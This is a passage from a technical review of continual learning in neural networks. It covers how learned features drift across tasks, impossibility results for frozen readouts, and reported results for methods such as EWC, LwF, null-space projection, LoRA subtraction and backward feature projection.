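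√( (1 − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K′) ).

The required movement is 35 degrees when the number of classes grows from two to four, 13 degrees from ten to twenty, and less than 2 degrees from 90 to 100. So even a simplex target requires less movement as classes accumulate. Wang and colleagues manage the shift with replay and a penalty that keeps each image's features close to those the previous network produced.

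### Reserving places for future classes

A designer who knows the total number of classes in advance can fix every class's target at the start. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse Inspired Feature-Classifier Alignment for Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning*, generated a simplex with one vertex for every class in the whole sequence and trained each class's features to reach its vertex. They analysed a simplified model that has no network and lets each feature vector move freely. In that model, the best features for every task lie exactly at the assigned vertices, however many classes or images each task contains, so the features of old classes never need to move. But because the model omits the network, the proof does not show that a real extractor can learn new classes without disturbing old ones.

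Their experiments mostly avoided this difficulty. They trained the extractor on 60 miniImageNet classes and then froze it. Eight further tasks each added five classes with five images per class. During these tasks, they kept training only a small projection layer after the extractor, using a stored average for each old class. Final accuracy was 50.0% with a trainable output layer and 56.7% with the fixed simplex. A loss function designed for fixed targets raised it to 58.3%.

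In *Neural Collapse Terminus* (2023), Yang, Yuan and colleagues built on an existing method, LUCIR, to apply the idea to extractors that keep training. They stored 20 images per class and penalized changes in the features. On a hundred ImageNet classes, half learned at the start and the rest in five steps, accuracy averaged over the steps was 79.3%, compared with 70.6% for LUCIR. With 25 steps, it was 75.0%, compared with 62.8%.

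Fixed targets did not stop the features from moving. New classes start far from their reserved positions, and pulling them there directly makes them dominate training, which displaces the old classes. Yang and colleagues therefore moved each new class's target gradually from the class's current average to its reserved position. This raised accuracy in the five-step version from 78.2% to 79.3%.

The number of future classes is usually unknown. Yang and colleagues reserved 1,000 places, used only 100 of them, and lost between 0.3 and 1.0 points. In *Fresh-CL* (2025), the number of places equals the number of feature dimensions. The distance between two vertices of a simplex with K places is √(2 + 2/(K − 1)), which is 2 for two classes and never falls below 1.41, so Wang and colleagues are wrong to object that the places in a very large simplex lie very close together. However, they found that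 accuracy fell as the reserved simplex grew. Another of their objections may explain this better, namely that places are assigned at random, without regard to the layout that the features develop on their own.

Yang and colleagues also tested perpendicular places, which scored 1.3 to 1.7 points below the simplex when both used gradual targets. The angle between places is unlikely to be the main cause, because the places in the 1,000-class simplex are 90.06 degrees apart, almost exactly perpendicular, and that simplex still beat the perpendicular layout in all three versions of the test. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that the drift-free layout harms old classes.

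Reserving a region of feature space for violins answers only the geometric argument. The network still has to learn what distinguishes a violin from a guitar before it can map either to the right region.

### A pair of tasks that defeats fixed readouts

Peng and Risteski (2022), in *Continual learning*, proved that on some task sequences every learner of the following kind fails, however much data and computing time it has. The learner has a fixed number of features, R(x), and a separate linear readout vᵢ for each task i. It is always told which task an input belongs to, and it outputs ⟨vᵢ, R(x)⟩. It may change the features during later tasks but not the readouts of earlier ones, since the data needed to refit them are gone. It must choose its features from a known family, which contains features that solve all the tasks perfectly with suitable readouts.

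The proof uses inputs of three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, drawn evenly from a ball of radius 1. The extractor has two adjustable weights, w₁ and w₂, and computes two features:

R(x) = ( (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)², (w₁x₂ + w₂x₃)² ).

The first task is to output x₂², and two solutions do this perfectly. With w = (0, 1), the features are (x₂², x₃²) and the readout should be (1, 0). With w = (1, 0), the features are (x₁², x₂²) and the readout should be (0, 1). The first task doesn't favour either solution.

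The target of the second task is then x₁² or x₃², each with probability one half. Suppose the learner chose the features (x₂², x₃²) and the second target is x₁². The old features contain no information about x₁, so they must change, and only weights close to (1, 0) work, up to a change of scale. Other mixtures of the two weights produce unwanted terms such as x₁x₂. For the input (0.1, 0.6, 0.2), the features change from (0.36, 0.04) to (0.01, 0.36). The correct answer to the first task is still 0.36, which is now the second feature, but the frozen readout still uses the first feature and returns 0.01.

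Hedging with a readout of (½, ½) doesn't help, because the output is then the average of two squares under either choice of weights, which is wrong for the first task. Peng and Risteski show that every readout fails for at least one of the two continuations, so any such learner has an error above 1/1000 on some task at least half the time.

This is the clearest case in which old features must move, because both tasks use the same inputs and two features cannot hold all three squares. But the failure comes from freezing the readout, and changing it from (1, 0) to (0, 1) would restore the first task completely. A third feature or a separate extractor for each task would also solve the problem. Peng and Risteski acknowledge that their proof does not rule out learners that go outside the given family of features in this way.

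The obstruction also depends on the features being non-linear. When they are linear functions of the input, Peng and Risteski give an algorithm that, under some assumptions about the data, provably learns every task without forgetting earlier ones. It changes the extractor only along directions that earlier tasks did not use. The features of old inputs may still drift, but only in directions that do not affect the old readouts' outputs.

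### Starting with features that are already good enough

If the extractor is sufficient from the start, none of these arguments applies. Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, argue that large pretrained models often meet this condition. They report results for a method called KLDA, which never changes the pretrained model. It expands the model's features with fixed random functions, then stores the average μ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. An expanded feature vector z gets the class score

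zᵀΣ⁻¹μ − ½ μᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

The averages and the covariance can be computed one task at a time, so the result does not depend on the order of the tasks. The table compares an ensemble version of KLDA with joint training, which here fine-tunes the same pretrained model (BART-base for text and DINOv2-base for images).

| Dataset | Frozen features | Joint training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC (text) | 96.62% | 95.33% | +1.29 |
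| Banking (text) | 93.03% | 91.36% | +1.67 |
| DBpedia (text) | 94.53% | 94.83% | −0.30 |
| HWU (text) | 89.78% | 88.60% | +1.18 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 98.45% | 98.54% | −0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 88.81% | 90.30% | −1.49 |
| Tiny ImageNet (images) | 83.18% | 86.43% | −3.25 |
| Stanford Cars (images) | 87.45% | 87.47% | −0.02 |

Fine-tuning BART-base on the same text tasks in sequence, without protection against forgetting, reached only 31% to 43%. With two larger language models, frozen features scored between 1.0 points below and 1.5 points above joint training. Since frozen features sometimes scored higher, joint training is not a true upper bound. It is one way of training on all the data, and this comparison was between a single fine-tuned model and an ensemble.

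On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the model with moved features still outperformed KLDA on frozen features. The gaps were 1.31 and 2.63 points with DINOv2-small, and slightly wider with the larger DINOv2-base. Part of the gap could come from the classifier, since KLDA models each class by its average and a shared covariance. Training an ordinary output layer jointly on the frozen features would separate the effect of the classifier from the effect of freezing the features.

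Momeni and Liu also argue that a continual learner should not change its features because, without the old data, it cannot repair the damage. This argument concerns what such a learner can achieve, so the best possible model could still have different features. They concede that a pretrained model may lack the features for a specialised domain, and in that case they recommend fine-tuning it on a large dataset from that domain before the sequence of tasks begins. This still changes the features, but earlier, and it requires the designer to know the domain in advance.

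*AnaCP* (2025) describes a compromise for cases where frozen features limit accuracy. The pretrained model stays fixed, and an added projection layer draws images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. A direct calculation updates this layer as tasks arrive, so the features the final classifier uses can still adapt.

Goswami, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, report a counterexample with specialised images. They started a small ResNet from ImageNet weights and trained it on either bird species (CUB-200) in ten tasks or car models (Stanford Cars) in fourteen, without storing old images. FeCAM, a method that freezes the extractor after the first task, reached a final accuracy of 51.8% on the birds and 37.5% on the cars. Their method, which keeps training the extractor and estimates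 how far the stored class prototypes should move, reached 58.0% and 45.1%. Training the extractor without moving the prototypes gave only 38.5% and 31.6%, less than freezing it.

Both sets of experiments include Stanford Cars. Frozen DINOv2 features matched joint training on it, but the ResNet's features after one task were clearly inadequate. So whether a dataset counts as specialised depends on what the extractor learned beforehand.

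### When old features must move

An insufficient extractor has to change, but it can do so in two ways without moving the features of old inputs. The network can add new features and keep the old ones, as the ensemble of saved copies described earlier did. Or it can move only the features of the new classes, as in the example where a second number was added for dogs and the second number for cats stayed at 0.

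Adding features works only while the network is allowed to grow or has unused dimensions. Moving only the new classes fails whenever the final model has to distinguish old inputs that had identical feature vectors. Suppose a network learned grand pianos and uprights as one class and gave them the same feature vector. If a later task requires telling them apart, the features of at least one have to move. The tasks in Peng and Risteski's proof have this form.

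Old features must move when the extractor has a fixed size and no unused dimensions, and its current features do not separate old inputs that the final model must tell apart. If the features just fail to separate an old class from a new one, the old class has to move only if the network cannot move the new class separately. In practice it often cannot, because the two classes share weights and often share useful features. For example, a string detector learned from violins will also respond to guitars. The network could learn to suppress that response, but it would need photographs of guitars, and it would lose a feature that helps to tell guitars from pianos.

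## Experiments that hold old features still

If new tasks need the old features to move, holding those features still should make the new tasks harder to learn. Three groups tested this prediction directly in 2026. Two penalised the movement of old features during training. The third saved a frozen copy of the extractor at every stage, so that no old feature was lost, and measured how far the resulting model still fell short of one trained on all the data so far.

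### Four training methods compared

Si and Qin trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes, split into 20 tasks of five classes. They compared plain training with the weight-penalty method EWC, the distillation method LwF, and replay of 300 stored images per class. They trained ten networks with each method.

With plain training, the network learned each new task and soon forgot the earlier ones. Under EWC the features hardly moved, but the network learned later tasks poorly. LwF gave moderate drift and moderate retention. Replay gave the best retention, even though the features for first-task images kept moving, faster in late layers than in early ones.

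In the last three of the network's four stages, the layout of these images changed slowly. CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 between consecutive checkpoints and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. In the first stage, CKA was only about 0.64 even between consecutive checkpoints, although individual vectors changed more slowly there than in later stages. A large component common to all images could explain this, because it would keep each vector similar to its earlier version, but CKA subtracts it.

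Si and Qin repeated the comparison between plain training and replay in a 256-unit recurrent network that learned 18 cognitive tasks, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus ("Go") or in the opposite direction ("Anti"). After plain training, accuracy on most earlier tasks was near chance. With replay of 300 stored trials per task, accuracy was at least 95% for almost every task at almost every checkpoint. The few exceptions included Go tasks tested just after the network had started on Anti tasks. The correlation between old and new activity over a whole trial fell to 0.59 at the widest separation, so the network was still solving its first task almost perfectly but with clearly different activity.

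These comparisons don't show that keeping features still caused EWC to learn poorly. Si and Qin set the EWC penalty so high that it nearly froze the network, and a weaker penalty would presumably have allowed more drift and more learning. The methods also differed in how well they retained old tasks and how far they moved the weights. To isolate the effect of drift, Si and Qin kept the training method the same and varied only how freely the old features could move.

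### Anchoring the first task's features

They did this by adding a penalty to replay training in the image network. Let z be a first-task image's activations just after the first task and z′ its current activations. The network then minimises

L = L_replay + λ · average of ( Σ‖z′ − z‖² / Σ‖z‖² ),

where the sums run over the first-task images and the average is over the network's last two stages. The fraction is the square of the relative drift r_F. For the piano photograph that moved from (2, 0.5) to (0.6, 1.9), it would be 3.92 / 4.25, or 0.92. The larger λ is, the more the network has to gain on the new task before such a movement pays off.

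The penalty left first-task accuracy almost unchanged but lowered accuracy on new tasks. Across values of λ, networks that drifted more also learned new tasks better. Architecture, data and replay memory were the same throughout, so this comparison is much stronger evidence than the one between methods.

Drift might itself help a network learn, or it might only accompany the weight changes that learning requires. The result is consistent with both explanations. Because the penalty also alters the optimisation problem, Si and Qin suggest varying drift while holding retention, new-task accuracy and total weight change equal.

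These experiments also leave open whether a less restrictive anchor would hinder new learning less. Their anchor penalises every displacement, including a rotation of all the features together, which later layers could easily correct. Penalising only changes in where the images sit relative to one another in feature space would leave the network more freedom.

The set-up also made it hard for the anchor to show any benefit. With 300 stored images per class, the network already performed well on the first task, so there was little forgetting to prevent. And because the network received the task's identity at test time, it never had to distinguish first-task classes from later ones.

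### When holding features still improves the final model

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning*, ran a similar experiment under harder conditions. Their four pretrained image networks (ResNet-18, DeiT-Tiny, MobileNetV3-Small and MLP-Mixer-B/16) had to choose among all the classes seen so far, with a replay memory of only 500 images. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, and 40 classes of CIFAR-100 into four tasks of ten.

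They wanted to know whether some directions of movement matter more than others. For each network and dataset, they recorded how the features of first-task images moved during the second task and subtracted the average movement. From six training runs they then extracted the 8 to 24 directions that recurred most consistently, and called the space these directions span a "scaffold". If the rows of D are the displacements of the images and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the scaffold, the share of movement inside it is

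‖DU‖²_F / ‖D‖²_F.

In separate runs, later tasks also moved the features along the scaffold more than along comparable random directions. The direction of this drift depended on what a network had learned early on. Deng and colleagues trained two copies of a network on different second tasks after a shared first task, then gave both the same further training. On average, each copy later drifted more along the directions that its own second task had established.

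They then penalised movement within the scaffold during the final task and, for comparison, movement along random directions. In their most careful comparison, there was as much movement along the random directions as within the scaffold during normal training, and they tuned the penalties to remove similar amounts of it. For all eight combinations of network and dataset, accuracy on the new task, averaged over five passes through the data, was 6.5 to 21.6 points lower when they restricted the scaffold.

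The size of that difference depends on whether the comparison matches the amount of movement removed or the penalty coefficient. The random directions often needed a much weaker penalty to remove the same amount of movement. In the ResNet, their coefficient was never above 1, compared with 100 for the scaffold. When Deng and colleagues used a coefficient of 100 for both, with ordinary random directions, restricting the scaffold reduced performance by only 0.4 to 8.3 points more than restricting the random directions, and in three of the eight cases the uncertainty range included zero.

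The final accuracies complicate the case for drift. The table compares normal training with the scaffold penalty after the last CIFAR-100 task.

| Network | New task: normal | New task: restricted | Old tasks: normal | Old tasks: restricted | All tasks: normal | All tasks: restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.4% | 82.7% | 58.3% | 61.4% | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 89.0% | 87.4% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 57.1% | 64.5% |
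| MobileNetV3-Small | 85.5% | 79.5% | 41.2% | 50.3% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 87.5% | 85.1% | 38.4% | 48.5% | 50.7% | 57.7% |

Holding old features more still raised overall accuracy for three of the four networks. Accuracy on the new task fell, but accuracy on the old tasks rose by more, and there were three times as many old classes as new ones. Restricting random directions with the same coefficient also raised overall accuracy, by 0.9 to 7.3 points, so most of the benefit didn't depend on choosing the scaffold. On CIFAR-10, the scaffold penalty lowered overall accuracy by 7.5 points for the ResNet and changed it by between −2.0 and +0.1 points for the others.

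Memory size may explain why Si and Qin found only harm from holding old features still. Before the last CIFAR-100 task, 500 stored images had to cover 30 classes, about 17 per class rather than 300. Replay from so few images protects old classes poorly, so drift does damage that a penalty can prevent. With a large memory, there is little damage to prevent, and the penalty mainly hinders new learning. Neither study varied memory size, so this explanation is untested, and the two also differed in pretraining and in whether the network was told the task. Deng and colleagues restricted the features during one task only. Over a longer sequence, the harm to new learning could add up.

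### Saving every old feature

Penalties like these limit old and new features together, because both depend on the same weights. The ensemble of saved copies, which Hess and colleagues had used to measure the damage from forgetting, instead keeps old features fixed while the current extractor changes freely.

In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, three of those researchers and Abhishek Jha then measured what the ensemble still lacks by comparing it with incremental joint training. In that method, a single network continues from its previous weights at every stage but trains on all the data collected so far. Forgetting can't explain a gap between the two, since the ensemble keeps everything. Loss of plasticity is also an unlikely explanation, because both go through the same number of training stages. The group attributes the remaining gap to "co-observation", which means training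 on old and new data together.

Their reasoning extends the earlier argument about cats and dogs. A network tends to learn shortcuts that are enough for its current task, so it may never learn a feature that neither dataset requires by itself. In that case, no saved copy contains the feature.

The group built a small example with MNIST digits. The first task was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images. The second was to tell small digits (0 to 4) from large ones (5 to 9) in images covered with random noise. The test combined the two by asking for odd or even in noisy images. The researchers trained a small network with three hidden layers for ten passes on each task, then fitted a linear probe to its features.

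The ensemble beat plain sequential training, so forgetting had done some harm, but incremental joint training beat the ensemble. One saved copy had learned to recognise odd digits from images without noise, and the other had learned to cope with noise only while sorting digits by size. Putting their features side by side did not produce features for recognising odd digits through noise. The network trained on both datasets together learned features that served both purposes.

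### The same data in four pieces

The researchers chose the tasks in that example to make the effect visible. For a more ordinary test, they used a set-up from *Chunking* (Lee and Storkey, 2023), which splits a dataset at random into chunks and trains on one chunk after another. The chunks all contain the same kinds of images, and only the individual examples differ. Even so, Lee and Storkey found that chunking accounted for about half of the gap between continual learning and ordinary training on all the data at once. Networks still forgot in this setting, and the continual-learning methods that Lee and Storkey tested did no better than plain training.

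The co-observation study used four chunks and gave every method the same number of training steps per chunk. The group trained ResNets with labels on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On ImageNet-100 they also trained networks without labels, using Barlow Twins, which makes the features of two altered versions of an image agree, and I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. The table gives linear-probe accuracy after the last chunk.

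| Training | CIFAR-100, with labels | ImageNet-100, with labels | ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | ImageNet-100, I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 64.64% | 78.27% | 69.25% | 53.83% |
| Ensemble of saved copies | 70.39% | 80.55% | 71.25% | 59.82% |
| Incremental joint | 74.29% | 82.75% | 73.50% | 62.64% |
| Joint from the start | 75.18% | 83.68% | 76.42% | 69.35% |

Keeping every old feature in an ensemble raised accuracy by 2.0 to 6.0 points over plain training. Incremental joint training, which sees all the data so far, added another 2.2 to 3.9 points. On ImageNet-100 with labels, the two gains were almost equal, at 2.3 and 2.2 points. The gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training also remained with ImageNet-100 split into 8 or 12 chunks.

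The bottom two rows differ by less than a point with labels but by 6.7 points for I-JEPA. The group attributes this difference to loss of plasticity. Incremental joint training also makes fewer passes over the later chunks than joint training from the start, which may account for part of the difference.

### How much old data replay needs

Replay mixes old images with new ones, so it can prevent forgetting and also restore some co-observation. The ensemble can be used to separate these two effects, because better retention alone can't produce a score above the ensemble's. The group stored 1,250, 6,250 or 12,500 images from each earlier ImageNet-100 chunk. By the last chunk, the stored images made up about 3%, 15% or 30% of the whole dataset. The largest buffer held about 40% of every earlier chunk.

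They also tested distillation, which stores no images. They used LwF when training with labels and CaSSLe for Barlow Twins. CaSSLe trains the network so that its old features remain predictable from its new ones. The figures below are percentage-point differences from the ensemble.

| Method | With labels | Barlow Twins | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 3% | −1.14 | −1.57 | −5.03 |
| Replay, 15% | 0.00 | +0.38 | −3.23 |
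| Replay, 30% | +0.72 | +1.34 | +0.39 |
| Distillation | −0.62 | +0.82 | not tested |
| Incremental joint | +2.20 | +2.25 | +2.82 |

The group concludes that a 15% buffer matches the ensemble and that a 30% buffer closes half of the remaining gap to incremental joint training. The Barlow Twins results fit this conclusion best. With labels, the largest buffer closed only about a third of the gap. For I-JEPA, the 15% buffer stayed well below the ensemble, and the 30% buffer's lead of 0.39 points is smaller than its standard error of 0.99. Small buffers seem to supply little co-observation, and even a large one seems to supply only part of it.

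Lanzillotta and colleagues found that small buffers prevented most representation forgetting, measured as the accuracy a network loses on old classes. The co-observation study, in which 3% replay did poorly, measures how good the features are for all the data. These results are compatible because a small buffer can preserve old distinctions without helping the network find better ones.

Distillation scored close to the ensemble. The group takes this as a sign that distillation preserves old features well but can't restore co-observation, since the old network it copies was never trained on the new data. This is plausible, but the two methods could have reached similar scores for different reasons. CaSSLe scored slightly above the ensemble, so it must have done more than preserve features.

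### The ensemble as a stand-in for a perfect learner

Everything above assumes that the ensemble forgets nothing. One result clearly supports this: the probe's accuracy on a chunk's training images never fell after the network had trained on that chunk. After four chunks, the ensemble also has four times as many features as a single network. The group reduced them to the original number by keeping the directions of greatest variance. This changed almost nothing when training used labels, raised the Barlow Twins score by 0.3 points, and lowered the I-JEPA score by 1.0. The ensemble still scored below incremental joint training in every case.

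A perfect learner could still do better than the ensemble. Each saved copy comes from a network that was forgetting as it trained, so later copies start from a poorer base than they would in a learner that remembered everything. The group checked this by building ensembles from networks trained with distillation. The LwF version did no better than the original, and the CaSSLe version did only slightly better. The check doesn't cover a second weakness. A linear probe can only add up features from different copies, while further layers could build a new feature out of two old ones. But combining several networks often raises accuracy even when nothing has been forgotten, which would make the ensemble overestimate how well a perfect learner would do. The true co-observation effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured gap.

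Random chunks also make it hard to separate the effect of co-observation from the ordinary benefit of a larger training set. In the last stage on CIFAR-100, the separately trained network passes about 100 times through 12,500 images, while incremental joint training passes about 25 times through 50,000. The separately trained network therefore has more opportunity to learn accidental regularities. If most of the guitars in one chunk happen to lie on carpets, carpet texture becomes a useful clue, which images from the other chunks would correct. The group's shortcut account covers this case too, but the missing features then need not be as distinctive as the noise-resistant ones in the MNIST example.

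The results show that preserving old features while freely adding new ones isn't enough to match a network trained on old and new data together, but not that the old features have to change. A learner with access to the old data and room for another extractor could train one on the combined data and add its features to those of the saved copies.

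## Trials of methods that limit drift

When Si and Qin penalised every movement of the old features, the network's new learning slowed. Designers of continual-learning methods therefore try to restrain drift selectively, so that the network can still learn. Their methods differ in what they hold in place: the weights, the outputs, each layer's response to old inputs, or only certain directions in feature space.

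### Penalties on weights and outputs

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the penalty on changes to weights that mattered for the old task. On a new task B, the network minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the old task and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-probability of the old predictions with respect to that weight. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 costs 0.5 if its Fisher information is 4, but only 0.00125 if it is 0.01.

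Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much of its performance on that task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and kept the first. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to at most 1 for human level. With plain training, the total score over ten games stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) again found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, this time on shuffled and rotated digits, but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

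EWC does not restrict features directly, so they can drift wherever the penalty on the weights is small. It also treats each weight separately. *Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning* (Magistri, Trinci and colleagues, 2024) calls this unrealistic because it ignores interactions between weights. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising both by 1 is harmful, but EWC gives both updates the same penalty.

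Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, constrained the outputs instead, by distillation from the old network. In their method, LwF, the network also trains to reproduce the probabilities that its old version gave the old classes on the new images. If p is one of these old probabilities and q the current one, the added loss is

L_old = −Σᵢ p̃ᵢ log q̃ᵢ, with p̃ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T),

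and q̃ follows from q in the same way. Li and Hoiem set T to 2, which gives small probabilities more weight. If the old network rates a saxophone photograph as 90% piano and 10% guitar, the targets become 75% and 25%.

LwF lets features move as long as the old output layer moves with them. If the features of pianos and guitars swapped places and their weight vectors did too, the outputs would stay the same, so the loss would not rise. Its weakness is that it preserves the old outputs only on new images, which Li and Hoiem acknowledge may represent the old task poorly. A network trained on new images of saxophones can keep its old responses to them while its responses to pianos change.

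### Updates that leave old responses unchanged

Null-space projection gives a stronger guarantee, because it restricts updates to those that have no effect on old inputs. Put the old inputs to one linear layer in the rows of a matrix X, and let W be the layer's weights, so that its outputs are XW. An update ΔW changes them to

X(W + ΔW) = XW + XΔW.

If XΔW = 0, the layer's outputs for all the old inputs stay the same. This condition means that each column of ΔW is orthogonal to every old input and so lies in the null space of X.

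The method does not have to store X, which has one row for every old input. The much smaller matrix XᵀX has the same null space, since XᵀXv = 0 implies vᵀXᵀXv = ‖Xv‖² = 0, and hence Xv = 0. If the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors spanning this space, the method replaces each proposed update G with

ΔW = NNᵀG.

Because XN = 0, XΔW is zero whatever G is.

The argument extends from one layer to the whole network. The old images never change, so the first layer's outputs for them stay fixed. These outputs determine the second layer's inputs, so those stay fixed too, and so on up to the features. The guarantee fails at any layer whose inputs for the old images have changed since the method recorded XᵀX.

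Suppose a layer receives pianos as (2, 1, 0), guitars as (1, 2, 0) and violins as (1, 1, 1). The old classes, pianos and guitars, use only the first two coordinates, so training may change only the weights that multiply the third. Raising one of these weights by 1 raises an output by 1 for violins and leaves it unchanged for pianos and guitars. But if an earlier layer has drifted and pianos now arrive as (2, 1, 0.3), the same update changes their output by 0.3. The next layer then receives an input that its stored matrix does not cover.

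Real features usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so they have no exact null space. Adam-NSCL, the best-known version of the method, therefore uses an approximate null space, made up of directions in which old inputs vary little. Updates in these directions still somewhat change every layer's outputs for old inputs.

Liu and Chang (2025), in *LoRA Subtraction for Drift-Resistant Space in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, reran Adam-NSCL and proposed an alternative that stores no information about old layer inputs. Both methods start from a pretrained vision transformer with frozen weights W₀. For each task they train only a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the product BA of two thin matrices, which they add to W₀. Before each new task, LoRA subtraction forms a temporary network with the weights

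W̃ = W₀ − Σ BⱼAⱼ,

where the sum runs over all earlier tasks. This follows earlier evidence that subtracting a task's weight change makes a model worse at that task and has little effect on unrelated ones. The method runs the new images through the temporary network and finds the directions in which each layer's inputs vary most. It then restricts training to those directions, which should be the ones that matter to the new task and not to the old ones.

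Old inputs may still have a component along these directions. If subtraction left the violins in the example at (1, 1, 1), an update along that direction would change the layer's output for pianos as much as for violins. The case for the method is therefore empirical. The table gives results for ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of 200 object classes. The last column shows the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from when each was learned to the end of a 25-task sequence.

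| Method | Final accuracy, 10 tasks | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA without protection | 74.5% | 56.8% | 44.9% | −27.5 points |
| Null-space projection | 72.2% | 62.0% | 49.8% | −3.9 points |
| LoRA subtraction | 74.7% | 74.2% | 72.1% | −3.9 points |

Liu and Chang attribute the decline of null-space projection to stored statistics that go out of date as features drift, but the approximate null space may instead have become too small to learn in. In their results with 25 tasks, null-space projection forgot no more than LoRA subtraction but ended 12 points lower in accuracy, so it must have learned the tasks less well initially. Adding the forgetting back to the final accuracy gives an average accuracy just after learning of roughly 66% for null-space projection, 78% for LoRA subtraction and 83% for unprotected training.

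LoRA subtraction also uses a loss that pushes new images away from stored prototypes of old classes, so it keeps some old statistics. The loss added little to accuracy, which averaged 58.6% over the stages of a 50-task sequence with neither component, 76.0% with the restricted updates alone and 77.9% with both. When Liu and Chang added the same loss to InfLoRA, another method that restricts LoRA updates, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 61.5%. They had found that InfLoRA's features drift steadily, and concluded that the stored prototypes no longer matched the positions of the old classes.

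### Allowing linear changes

An exact match between old and new features also prevents changes that would do no harm. Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023), in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*, therefore require only that a linear map can recover the old features from the new ones. If z is an image's old feature vector and z′ its new one, the loss is

‖Az′ − z‖,

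where the matrix A trains together with the network. This is close to the distance D of Kim and colleagues, turned from a measurement into a training objective.

As with D, a close enough fit preserves the old linear distinctions. If the weight vector w separated pianos from guitars in the old features, Aᵀw separates them in the new ones. Features can rotate, stretch or shrink without penalty, since A can undo these changes. They can also extend into unused directions that A maps to zero, which leaves room for new classes.

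Gu and colleagues measured how much of a network's feature space its classes use. They trained a ResNet-18 jointly on CIFAR-100 and kept only the directions in which its features varied most. About ten of the 512 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy with ten classes, and about 80 with a hundred classes. Under unprotected sequential training, the number of directions with large variance did not grow as classes accumulated, because the variance along the directions for earlier classes shrank.

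Backward Feature Projection (BFP) does not itself update the output layer's weights from w to Aᵀw, so Gu and colleagues combined it with DER++, a method that replays stored images together with the network's earlier outputs for them. The table shows final class-incremental accuracy for DER++ alone and with each of three ways of tying new features to old ones.

| Dataset and stored images | DER++ | Exact match | Linear map (BFP) | Nonlinear map | Joint training |
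|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 65.4% | 68.4% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 72.7% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 76.6% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 38.9% | 43.8% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 52.7% | 56.6% | 57.9% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 4,000 | 41.2% | 42.4% | 43.4% | 42.9% | 59.6% |

Requiring new features to match the old ones exactly improved on replay alone, and in four of the five rows it accounted for more than half of BFP's total gain. Allowing linear changes added another 1.0 to 3.8 points. Allowing nonlinear changes gave no consistent further gain, perhaps because the output layer is linear and can only use information that a linear map can recover.

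An exact match holds back learning partly because the loss applies to new images as well as stored ones. The old network may give images of a new class, such as violins, features that are useless for recognising them, and an exact match penalises any change to those features. On CIFAR-10, exact matching kept CKA between old and new features high for both seen and unseen classes, while BFP kept it high only for seen classes. With DER++ on its own, CKA was low for both.

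### Penalising only what affects the output

Magistri and colleagues chose the permitted directions by their effect on the predictions. With a softmax output, the slope of the log-probability of class y with respect to the feature vector is

g_y = A_y − Σ_c p_c A_c,

where A_c is the weight vector of class c and p_c its predicted probability. Averaging g_y g_yᵀ over the predicted classes and the task's images gives a matrix E. While learning the next task, the network pays a penalty for each displacement δ of a feature vector:

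δᵀ(λE + ηI)δ.

The first term penalises movement that changes the predictions. The second adds a small penalty for all movement, because E is accurate only for small displacements. Magistri and colleagues set λ to 10 and η to 0.1.

For two classes and a single image, the first term is λp(1 − p)⟨A₁ − A₂, δ⟩², so the displacement affects it only by changing the difference between the two scores. The piano photograph at the start had a lead of 1.5, so p = 0.82. The penalty would be about 12.1 for its harmful displacement of (−1.4, 1.4) and 0.2 for the harmless (1, 1). With K classes, E restricts at most K − 1 directions, all in the subspace that Lanzillotta and colleagues call active.

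Magistri and colleagues store no old images, so they compute the penalty on new ones, as Li and Hoiem did with their penalty on outputs. They tested whether E still identifies the directions that matter for old classes. After three tasks on CIFAR-100, they added noise to the features along the main directions of the latest E, and accuracy fell on all three tasks. Adding the same kind of noise in the remaining directions did not affect accuracy.

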